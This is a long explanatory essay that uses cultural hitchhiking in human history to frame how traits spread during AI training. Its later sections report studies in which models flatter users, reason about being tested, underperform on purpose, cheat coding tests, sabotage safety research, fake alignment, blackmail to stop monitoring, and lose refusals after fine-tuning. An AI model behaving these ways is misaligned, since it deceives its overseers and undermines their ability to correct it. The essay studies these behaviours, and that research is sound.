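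Hitchhiking weakened when the technology was easy to copy. When communities could adopt it but it did not raise births, most adopted at least part of it. Most of these communities descended from the eight local ones, so they farmed like the newcomers but kept the local customs. When the technology did raise births, faster growth strengthened the association between technology and customs, and easier adoption weakened it. Carrignon and colleagues assumed that a community was as likely to replace a better technique with a worse one as the reverse. They expect a preference for the better technique would have produced more hitchhiking.

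They conclude that strong hitchhiking needs at least one of three conditions: a technology that others rarely adopt, a large growth advantage, or migrants who relearn the customs of their new community. They think the first two probably held when farming spread into Europe. Limited evidence supports the third, since people with recent hunter-gatherer ancestry in early farming cemeteries in Central Europe were usually buried like farmers. Marriage rules also affect language. *Kinship structures create persistent channels for language transmission* compares the genes and languages of 982 people from 25 villages on two neighbouring Indonesian islands, and reports strong evidence that languages follow the mother's or the father's line when marriage keeps moving people between communities in one direction.

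### Whale families and their DNA

Genes can also spread with culture. Mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit only from their mothers, varies unusually little in several species of whale whose daughters stay with their mothers for life. In *Cultural selection and genetic diversity in matrilineal whales* (1998), the biologist Hal Whitehead proposed that culture could be the cause. If one family learns a better way of living, such as a new way to find food, and teaches it to its young, the family will multiply and its mitochondrial DNA will spread, even if that DNA makes no difference to survival.

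A past population collapse could also have removed the variety in mitochondrial DNA, but it should have reduced variety in the rest of the genome too, and Whitehead, Vachon and Frasier point out in *Cultural Hitchhiking in the Matrilineal Whales* that variety there is little reduced. Favourable mutations in the mitochondrial DNA are possible, but it isn't clear why they would have spread only through matrilineal species. The review supports hitchhiking as the explanation in sperm whales, which live in clans with their own patterns of clicks. In killer whales it is one of several possible causes, and too little is known about the other three species.

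Hitchhiking needs fairly special conditions. In the simulations in *Genetic diversity in the matrilineal whales* (Whitehead, 2005), groups had to split fairly often and exchange fewer than about ten migrants per generation, and mutation and cultural change had to be slow. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* models a neutral gene that occurs alongside a useful invention. In the version where children favour one parent as a teacher, hitchhiking is appreciable only if they rarely learn from the other parent.

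### Latin in the west and the east

In 400 BC Latin was the language of a small area around Rome, and the surrounding peoples spoke Etruscan, Oscan and many other languages. By the end of the western empire, in the fifth century AD, most people in what are now Italy, Spain, Portugal and France spoke Latin. On the hitchhiking account, Rome's army, roads and courts spread Latin because it was the language the Romans happened to speak. If the Oscan-speaking Samnites had won their wars against Rome, Spaniards might now speak a descendant of Oscan.

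The rival account is that Latin helped the people who learned it. A Gaul who spoke it could plead in a Roman court, trade over long distances and hold office, so he would probably do better than an equally rich and able neighbour who spoke only Gaulish. In Lande and Arnold's formula, *b* is positive. But this benefit came from who else spoke Latin and owed little to its grammar. The linguist David Crystal makes the same argument about English, which he thinks became a world language because of British and American power. He says simple grammar can't be the reason, since Latin spread widely despite its many word endings.

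The eastern half of the Roman Empire shows the limits of the hitchhiking account, because Rome conquered it but Latin never replaced Greek there. Greek was already the language of trade, schooling and administration around the eastern Mediterranean, so an ambitious Syrian gained less from learning Latin than an ambitious Gaul did. Conquest alone therefore doesn't spread a language. Local people also need a reason to switch, and they have less reason when a language they already use gives them access to trade, schooling and government across a large region.

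A trait that is useless in itself can still benefit its bearers once enough other people have it. Similarly, if users and software came to expect the habits of the most common AI model, a rival with different habits would be at a disadvantage, even if nobody had preferred the common habits to begin with.

### Christianity and the Roman state

Christianity first spread through the Roman Empire without the state's help. Constantine began to favour the church with money and privileges in 312, and Theodosius made Christianity the official religion in 380. Some later rulers imposed it by force. In the 780s Charlemagne made hiding to avoid baptism punishable by death in conquered Saxony, and in the Americas Christianity arrived with Spanish armies and European diseases. In such cases conquest explains most of the spread, and a different religion would probably have spread just as widely if the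 conquerors had held it.

The sociologist Rodney Stark argued in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) that the religion helped its followers survive and raise more children before any emperor supported it. Christians nursed one another through the great epidemics of the second and third centuries, when food and water alone could save many of the sick. They also condemned the common practice of abandoning unwanted infants. Stark calculated that 1,000 Christians in AD 40, growing by 40% a decade, would have become 6.3 million by 300, about a tenth of the empire's population, and nearly 34 million by 350.

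Before 312 the state offered Christians no advantage and sometimes persecuted them, so hitchhiking on imperial power can't explain Christianity's growth up to that point. If the rate stayed at 40% afterwards, Constantine's support added little. But Stark chose that rate to fit rough estimates of the number of Christians, and the accounts of Christian nursing come mostly from Christian writers. His calculation shows that steady growth could have produced the numbers without mass conversions, but not why people joined.

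### The dispute over moralising gods

Some psychologists, including Ara Norenzayan, argue that belief in gods who punish people for wronging each other helps strangers cooperate, so societies with such gods grow larger and displace others. In that case, selection would favour the belief directly. Alternatively, societies may grow for other reasons and acquire moralising gods as they grow.

In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse, Peter Turchin and colleagues tested this in a *Nature* paper, using coded records from Seshat, a database of past societies. The records covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. They measured each society's complexity, including its population and government, and whether its people believed that supernatural powers enforced morality. They reported that moralising gods tended to appear only after a society had passed about a million people, too late to have caused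 its early growth.

Bret Beheim and colleagues then found that Seshat had no information for 61% of the data points on moralising gods, mostly from societies of under a million people, and that the analysis had counted these gaps as absence of such gods. Many small early societies left no writing, so they may have had moralising gods that we know nothing about. When Beheim and colleagues used only the known values, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, moralising gods came before the growth instead of after it. They also warned that serious problems remained in the data, so the reversed result is not firm evidence for Norenzayan's side either.

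Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a revised analysis, which again found no sign that moralising gods had driven the growth of societies. Warfare and the resources to support it seemed to promote both large societies and moralising religion. If they are right, the two go together because they have a common cause. This differs from hitchhiking because societies could come to believe in such gods independently, instead of inheriting the belief from one successful founder. In both cases, a society without the belief would have grown just as fast.

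Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI models. If they test only the most capable models for some value and treat the untested ones as lacking it, the value will seem to appear only once models become capable.

### Telling a carried trait from a useful one

A trait's frequency is weak evidence of why it spread. In *Cultural linkage*, Yeh, Fogarty and Kandler (2019) simulated 1,000 people with five traits, each with four variants. People tended to copy whoever was doing best but couldn't see which trait was responsible. Links between traits formed and broke at random, and anyone who copied one trait also tried to copy those linked to it. A useful variant typically reached about 90% of the population, and it often carried a rare neutral variant to more than half. At that point, the variety left in the neutral trait often looked the same as in a trait that people had copied for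 its benefits or because it was common.

Harmful variants also hitchhiked, but less often than neutral ones, and they declined sooner after the useful variant had spread. Once almost everyone had the useful variant, the harmful trait was the main remaining difference between people who did well and people who did badly, so selection began to act on it. Neutral variants stayed common until chance and innovation restored variety. Watching a trait after the spread has finished therefore helps to distinguish harmful traits from neutral ones. For AI models, a value that customers mildly dislike might decline only after rivals have caught up on capability, when customers can choose on other grounds.

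Ancient DNA can show whether a custom moved with people or passed between them. One distinctive type of pottery spread across much of Europe about 4,500 years ago. *Beyond broad strokes* (2019), a review of ancient-genome research, reports that the people buried with it in Iberia had few genetic connections to those in central Europe, and that the style therefore spread between the two regions mainly by copying. Iñigo Olalde and colleagues found that in Britain, by contrast, the pottery arrived with migrants whose descendants replaced about 90% of the island's gene pool.

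Researchers have also used DNA to test the archaeologist Colin Renfrew's proposal that farmers carried the Indo-European languages into Europe and the Dravidian languages into India, where Indo-European languages arrived in a later expansion. Science News' *DNA indicates how ancient migrations shaped South Asian languages and farming* reports no genetic trace in South Asia of the Near Eastern farmers who brought farming to Europe. Local people either invented farming or learned about it from others, and herders from the Eurasian steppe brought the Indo-European languages. That fits a later expansion, but farming had no obvious part in it. DNA can identify the people who brought a language, but it can't show whether the language gave them any advantage.

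The order of events is better evidence about causes, unless gaps in the record produce that order. Joseph Watts and colleagues used a family tree of languages to reconstruct the history of 96 Austronesian cultures, from Madagascar to the Pacific. Belief in some form of supernatural punishment tended to come before complex political organisation, while belief in a moralising high god tended to follow it. A useful trait should also change differently from a decorative one. On Polynesian canoes, structural features that affected survival at sea changed more slowly than decorations, presumably because altering them often led to the loss of the canoe.

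Experiments can test for a direct effect within one society, where everyone has much the same technology. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked 591 people in eight communities around the world to divide coins between a distant stranger of the same religion and either themselves or a neighbour. People who thought their god knew more about human behaviour and punished it more gave more to the strangers. This supports the idea that such beliefs encourage cooperation, but it doesn't show that they help a society expand. Researchers can test AI values more directly than religious beliefs, by giving users two versions of the same model that differ in a single value and counting how many users return to each.

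## Traits that rise during reinforcement learning without being rewarded

A trait can also spread inside a single AI model during training, where researchers can measure every step. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually continues with reinforcement learning. The developer samples several of the model's answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring answers more likely, then repeats this with new questions, often for thousands of rounds. For maths and code, a program can do the scoring by checking the final number or running the code, and researchers call such scores verifiable rewards.

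GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If they all score the same, the model learns nothing from that question. The score depends only on the result, but training makes the whole text of a successful answer more likely, including its tone and any remarks about what the grader might want.

### Price's equation inside one model

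*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats all the answers a model could give as a population in which each answer's share is its probability. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The model's trait level is the average of s over all answers, weighted by probability.

A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor, ω. Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω over the old answers must be 1. The new trait level is the average of ω × s over the old answers, and the change is therefore

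average(ω × s) − average(s)

Since the average of ω is 1, multiplying the second term by it makes no difference:

average(ω × s) − average(ω) × average(s)

This is the definition of the covariance of ω and s. If training also changes how much of the trait a given answer has, the change needs a second term:

change in trait level = covariance(ω, s) + average(ω × change in s)

The result is George Price's equation, applied to answers instead of animals. The first term is selection and the second is transmission. Transmission is zero for a trait visible in the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission can matter for a trait measured inside the model, because the same text may produce different internal activity after training.

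Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers but 40% of the wrong ones begin with a compliment. Overall, 50% do. If a training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong one by 0.8, the share becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. Compliments have become more common even though the reward didn't depend on them. If training kept treating all correct answers alike, the share would never pass 60%, so a trait that spreads this way doesn't necessarily become universal.

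A trait can rise this way without one model beating another. If the same equation were applied to a population of models, the whole rise would count as a change between a model and its successor, so it would fall under the transmission term.

### A trait that earns nothing

Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, instead of on a language model. Each answer has a hidden quality that sets its chance of earning a reward, and either has or lacks a trait. The researchers chose how strongly the trait correlated with quality, but the reward never depended on the trait itself.

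Over 2,000 training steps, the trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. Rewards followed the same course in every version. A good answer without the trait would have earned just as much, so this is hitchhiking in the strict sense. A trait that none of the answers has can't spread, however strongly it might have correlated with quality.

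### Following the user's hint

The second experiment used a real but very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters. It answered arithmetic questions with four options, after a hint such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and one set of runs had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, Soubki and colleagues gave the trained models 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often a model chose a wrong option when the hint named that option and when it named another. After 100 training steps, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The other models hardly reacted to hints. The sum of the covariances over training came within 0.033 of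 the measured change in sycophancy, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the hint.

The researchers present this as a trait that rose without the reward targeting it. But following the hint had an effect on reward, as the expected scores of a model that can't do the sum show:

| Share of hints that are right | Correct answers if it follows the hint | If it guesses | If it picks one of the other three options | What the trained models did with wrong hints |
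|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 30% | Mostly ignored them |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Mostly ignored them |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 17% | Followed almost all |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 8% | Followed almost all |
| 90% | 90% | 25% | 3% | Followed almost all |

This model is tiny and had at most 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each answer, which left no room to work the answer out. By copying the hints, which were right half the time, it could earn twice the reward it would get from guessing, so *b* is positive in the formula for direct and indirect selection. A model that could work out every answer would gain nothing from the hints.

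Copying the hint increases reward by making the answer more likely to be correct. Comparing only correct answers hides this benefit, because those that agree with the hint earn no more than those that don't.

An unwanted trait is harder to remove when the trait itself helps the model earn reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows the trait. In the simulation, the model could often avoid the penalty and lose little reward by choosing good answers that lack the trait. With hints that are right 75% of the time, a penalty for agreeing with the hint would have to exceed two-thirds of the reward for a correct answer before copying stopped being the better strategy. A model that still couldn't do arithmetic would then get far fewer answers right.

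Soubki and colleagues open with the male long-tailed widowbird, whose tail is about half a metre long, and describe the tail as going with fitness without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success, which suggests that the tail does contribute to fitness. Their other example is a better case of traits spreading without being selected for. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

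### Fifteen features inside a larger model

In the third experiment, the researchers examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, while it trained on school maths problems for 20 steps. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some text. Before training, they picked five features that were more active in correct answers, five that were less active in them, and five controls that had almost no correlation with correctness.

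Training changed only the layers above the one being measured, so a given text always produced the same reading and the transmission term was zero. Features that went with correct answers generally became more active, and those that went with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change came in the first three to five steps, although the share of correct answers kept growing, from 16% near the start to 63% near the end. For the ten non-control features, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where perfect predictions would give 1 for both.

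In a further run, Soubki and colleagues trained every layer, so the readings could change. Transmission was about 55% as large as the total change for features associated with correct answers, but only about 2% for those associated with wrong ones. In the first three steps, selection raised one feature's activity by about 0.10, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15 because the same text began to produce weaker readings. Anyone who measured only the total would have wrongly concluded that training selected against the feature.

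The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Price's equation is an identity. It holds for any two sets of probabilities, so a gap between prediction and measurement can come only from sampling error. Calculating ω also requires the model from after the training step, so the equation can break down a change that has already happened but can't forecast one, as the researchers acknowledge. The correlations they measured before training did indicate the direction of most changes, but not their size. The researchers also didn't identify what any of the 15 features represents, so the features may have nothing to do with values.

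### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

To forecast the effects of training, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) assume in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that training reaches the best possible balance between earning rewards and staying close to the starting model. They can then calculate the trained model's probabilities from the starting model alone, and the change in safety again depends on a covariance, here between safety and success. If safe answers succeed as often as unsafe ones, training on verifiable rewards leaves safety unchanged.

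In tests on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using about 1,400 harmful or provocative prompts, reinforcement learning on maths and code lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average. Two models that other teams had trained to copy worked solutions, rather than with reinforcement learning, gave harmful answers about 25 percentage points more often than the model they both started from.

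But much of the average fall came from a maths model that initially gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in the largest set, and fell to 53% or 38% depending on the training method. The safest starting model got worse on those prompts, rising from 9.9% to 15.7%, though this was still much better than the 27.5% and 50.3% it reached when trained to copy solutions. So reinforcement learning on maths did little damage to refusals, but it did weaken them somewhat in the safest model.

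Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition maths and then gave them questions that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models said "I don't know" by more than 80%. The rate falls because, when every training question has an answer, saying "I don't know" always earns nothing, while a guess sometimes earns a point. The reward therefore favours guessing directly, although it doesn't measure confidence.

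When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the three larger models declined 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions, up from less than 10% without the change. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still answered nearly all the unanswerable maths questions. Accuracy on ordinary maths fell by up to ten points, though in most comparisons by two or fewer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced willingness to abstain as a side effect, along with badly calibrated confidence, looser adherence to instructions, and more openings for safety and privacy problems because the models write out longer reasoning.

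### A habit that spread to the next model

Cho and colleagues' formula works on one prompt at a time, and in Soubki's table, training on one prompt doesn't change the answers to any other. A real model uses the same parameters for every answer, so a habit can spread to prompts where nobody rewarded it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its goblin mentions. Its researchers compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't, which in effect tests whether the trait covaries with reward. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

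OpenAI applied the score that rewarded creature words such as "goblin" only to the Nerdy personality, but these words also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's own outputs then became training examples, which reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the score, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because the habit came from a score that rewarded it unintentionally, OpenAI could remove it from later training without giving up any capability that people wanted.

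### Reasoning about the test

A more worrying trait rose in a much larger model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines a stage of o3's training that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model deceives people or breaks rules. During this stage, the share of these tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming, the researchers' broader term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that the task doesn't mention, also rose on tests of engineering ability.

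Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, which increased in one test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also didn't become much better at telling tests from real use when asked afterwards, so its inclination to mention testing may have changed more than its ability to recognise it. In another test, where the model learned that a high quiz score would stop its deployment, its talk of being tested rose significantly during training, but not when the researchers changed the rule so that a low score would stop it. Bad behaviour rose in some tests and stayed at a similarly high level in others. Successful cheating on the training tasks remained very rare.

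Metagaming may earn reward itself rather than hitchhike, since the researchers suspect that it is broadly useful for getting high scores. A model that asks which hidden checks its code must pass may write code that passes more of them, much as a model may score higher by following a hint that is usually right. The researchers didn't measure whether answers with such reasoning scored higher than answers without it. If those answers do score higher, a developer that removes the habit may lose some capability.

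In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks earns reward. They took an early and a late version of the model from the same o3 run and trained each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The late version lied in about 87% of cases after the first set, close to its usual rate, but in 9% after the second. The researchers see some evidence that this dependence developed during training, and they expect it to grow in future models.

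Anthropic's models show a similar trend. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic says the model voiced awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on another Anthropic model, describes a rise over two recent models, although one set of measurements showed the opposite. Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers change much else between versions. But OpenAI and Anthropic train separate lineages of models, and if similar training produces the same trait in both, even a soft sweep won't preserve variety in that trait.

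Other traits improved over the same period. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 flatters users and invents facts much less than Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that Sonnet 5 is harder to misuse, though slightly more discouraging or preachy. Developers can measure flattery in a model's answers and train against it.

OpenAI compared o3 at the end of its capability training with the released version and found that later training had mixed effects on metagaming. In a coding task that is impossible to complete, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the quiz where a high score would stop deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that pushes the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether this last result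 meant that the model had become more honest or that it had learned to leave metagaming out of its written thoughts.

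## Narrow training that changes a model's wider behaviour

The spread of ChatGPT's goblins beyond the Nerdy personality is a case of pleiotropy, in which a single change affects several traits. Belyaev's foxes are the familiar example from biology. His team selected the animals only for their reactions to people and, according to *Human Social Evolution*, bred from about the tamest 10% of each generation. *The domestication of the larynx* treats the spots and floppy ears, which appeared within six generations, as by-products of selection for tameness.

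On this account, genes that make a fox tamer also affect its coat and ears. Linkage between separate genes would look the same at first, but breeders could cross tame, spotted foxes with plain ones and eventually select tame foxes without spots, which they couldn't do if the same gene caused both traits. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* warns that traits can change together without sharing a gene. The foxes' ancestors had already spent about 50 years in captivity, so some of the new traits may have been present from the start and become common by chance.

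Likewise, a developer who wants to remove a value produced by a useful training method has to change the method or counteract the value with further training. Researchers can test for pleiotropy more easily in models than breeders can in foxes, because they can train identical copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions but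 6% on 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment, which suggests that the model learned something from what the insecure code implied about its author's intentions.

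Later work complicates the second control. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers worded the questions like the training requests. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of question. In Nadaf's tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the teaching version led to 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, no better than the 1.8% to 5.2% from the plain insecure code.

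Harmful advice produces a stronger and more consistent effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in one of three fields, then asked them Betley's eight questions. Another model judged the answers. They trained control models on good advice in the same field.

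| Model | Medical | Legal | Security | Good-advice controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0–0.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0–0.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0–0.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0% |

### Characters learned from text

A language model learns from its pretraining text to write as many kinds of people, including villains. Researchers at OpenAI think that training on bad advice strengthens one of these characters, because a malicious character gives bad advice more often. The character's other habits then appear on every topic. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters among the features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-4o's internal activity. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on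 quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it also became misaligned. A reward is only a number and contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspect that training drew on something the model already had. Some of the retrained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

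Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature experiments on their four models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful datasets had, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Only about a fifth of the features they had picked as likely causes led to misalignment. They then collected web pages that activate these features, mostly stories of villains and domination. Training on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from them did. Training a model to answer like a villain therefore seems to matter more than training it on text about villains.

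Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful training. He had the Qwen model read identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects. Blocking that shared part during harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one model.

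This leaves the question of why training doesn't teach only bad medical advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites two studies by Soligo and colleagues. In the first, models trained on different narrow datasets changed in nearly the same internal direction. In the second, they argue that training finds a general change of character more easily than a change limited to one subject.

### Cheating on coding tests

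Nobody adopts a model because its code is insecure, so selection would not spread training on insecure code. Cheating is more likely to spread, because a model that finds loopholes in its tests scores higher, and a developer who doesn't notice the loopholes will prefer it.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks with exploitable scoring, and gave it hints about the exploits. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Some of this behaviour persisted in particular contexts after later training on human ratings. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training instructions that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to broader misalignment. Similarly,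 in the insecure code experiment, stating that the code was for teaching changed what the model learned from the same answers.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected outputs. They then checked for misaligned behaviour, such as framing a colleague or using blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never discovered cheating, and inoculated models scored about the same as the models from those runs. Closing the loopholes also kept misalignment low.

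They then tried to teach the model the more lenient view of cheating in advance, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't been trained on the documents. So a developer can't predict how later training will affect a model from its stated opinions.

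In a replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it gave no broadly misaligned answers, but it deceived and sabotaged oversight more often.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that customers who train a model on ordinary office tasks can accidentally weaken its refusals. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 31.8% of harmful requests harmfully, up from 5.5%. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

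The newest measurements depend greatly on the training method. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained two models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either adjusting all the parameters or using LoRA, which uses less computing and trains a small set of additional parameters. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

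| Model and method | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before and after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% → 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% → 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, all parameters | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% → 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% → 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that safety collapsed while other abilities declined much less. That holds after training on 100 examples, although Llama's exam score fell by almost 14 points. After 5,000 examples, the fully retrained Llama did little better than guessing, and hardly anyone would release it. In the LoRA rows, which describe models people would actually use, the safety loss is large for Llama and small for Qwen. Extra safety training beforehand didn't reliably help. With 10,000 additional refusal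 examples, Llama's figure after 5,000 LoRA examples fell to 31.2%, but Qwen's rose to 16.7%.

The retrained models still detected which requests were harmful. Guo and colleagues still found a signal for refusing inside the retrained Llama, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the retrained one restored nearly all the preference for refusing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in audio models, which stop refusing but still detect harm.

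If thousands of people adapt open-weight models in this way, refusals will become rarer among the derived models, much as restrictive licences did in the model families that Laufer and colleagues traced. Some people also remove refusals deliberately, but refusals would become rarer even if nobody did.

### When training makes a model more careful

The same coupling can also improve behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which left only 0.1% misaligned answers. Training it on a similar amount of correct health advice left 0.5%. This shows that training on competent work can move a damaged model back towards its usual character, but not that it would improve a sound one.

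There is a little evidence that harmless training can make sound models safer too. In the table above, LoRA training on 100 harmless examples slightly reduced harmful answers in both sound models, though each figure rests on only two runs. Reinforcement learning on maths and code also lowered the average rate of harmful answers in Cho and colleagues' experiments, though not in the model that was safest to begin with.

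Reasoning can help a model apply its safety rules. In 2024 OpenAI trained its o-series models to recall the text of these rules and reason about them before answering. The company reported that the models resisted more attempts to get round the rules and refused fewer harmless requests. These improvements were not a side effect of capability training, since OpenAI taught the rules directly, but the method depends on a model that can reason. Dubiński and colleagues found a smaller benefit from reasoning. When they trained models to give false answers to trivia questions, the models whose examples included written reasoning were less likely to become misaligned in other conversations.

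### What it costs to separate them

Whether narrow training improves or worsens a model's wider behaviour depends largely on the sort of author the examples imply. Training on secure code and training on insecure code exercise much the same skill but push the model in opposite directions. The size of the effect depends more on how far training moves the parameters and on the starting model, as the difference between Llama and Qwen shows. Developers can control most of these factors, and several of the remedies take little effort. Guo and colleagues restored refusals completely with 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after training on 5,000. Adding the safety examples had little effect on exam scores in most tests.

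However, a remedy for misalignment may seem to work on the standard test questions and still fail in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked it to format them like code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked much better, though 0.4% of answers in the code format were still misaligned. With inoculation prompting, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious seemed fine without a system prompt, but became misaligned when given some harmless instructions, such as one to be truthful.

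Remedies that act on the shared structure interfere more with a model's learning or performance. When Nadaf blocked the persona activity, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. That doesn't matter if the behaviour is bad advice, but it would if the same structure supported a skill that customers wanted. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a training method that protects refusals while a model learns new tasks. In its test on harmful training data, a protected Qwen model scored 63.5% on school maths, against 72.5% with ordinary LoRA. A developer competing on maths scores would have a reason to leave the protection out.

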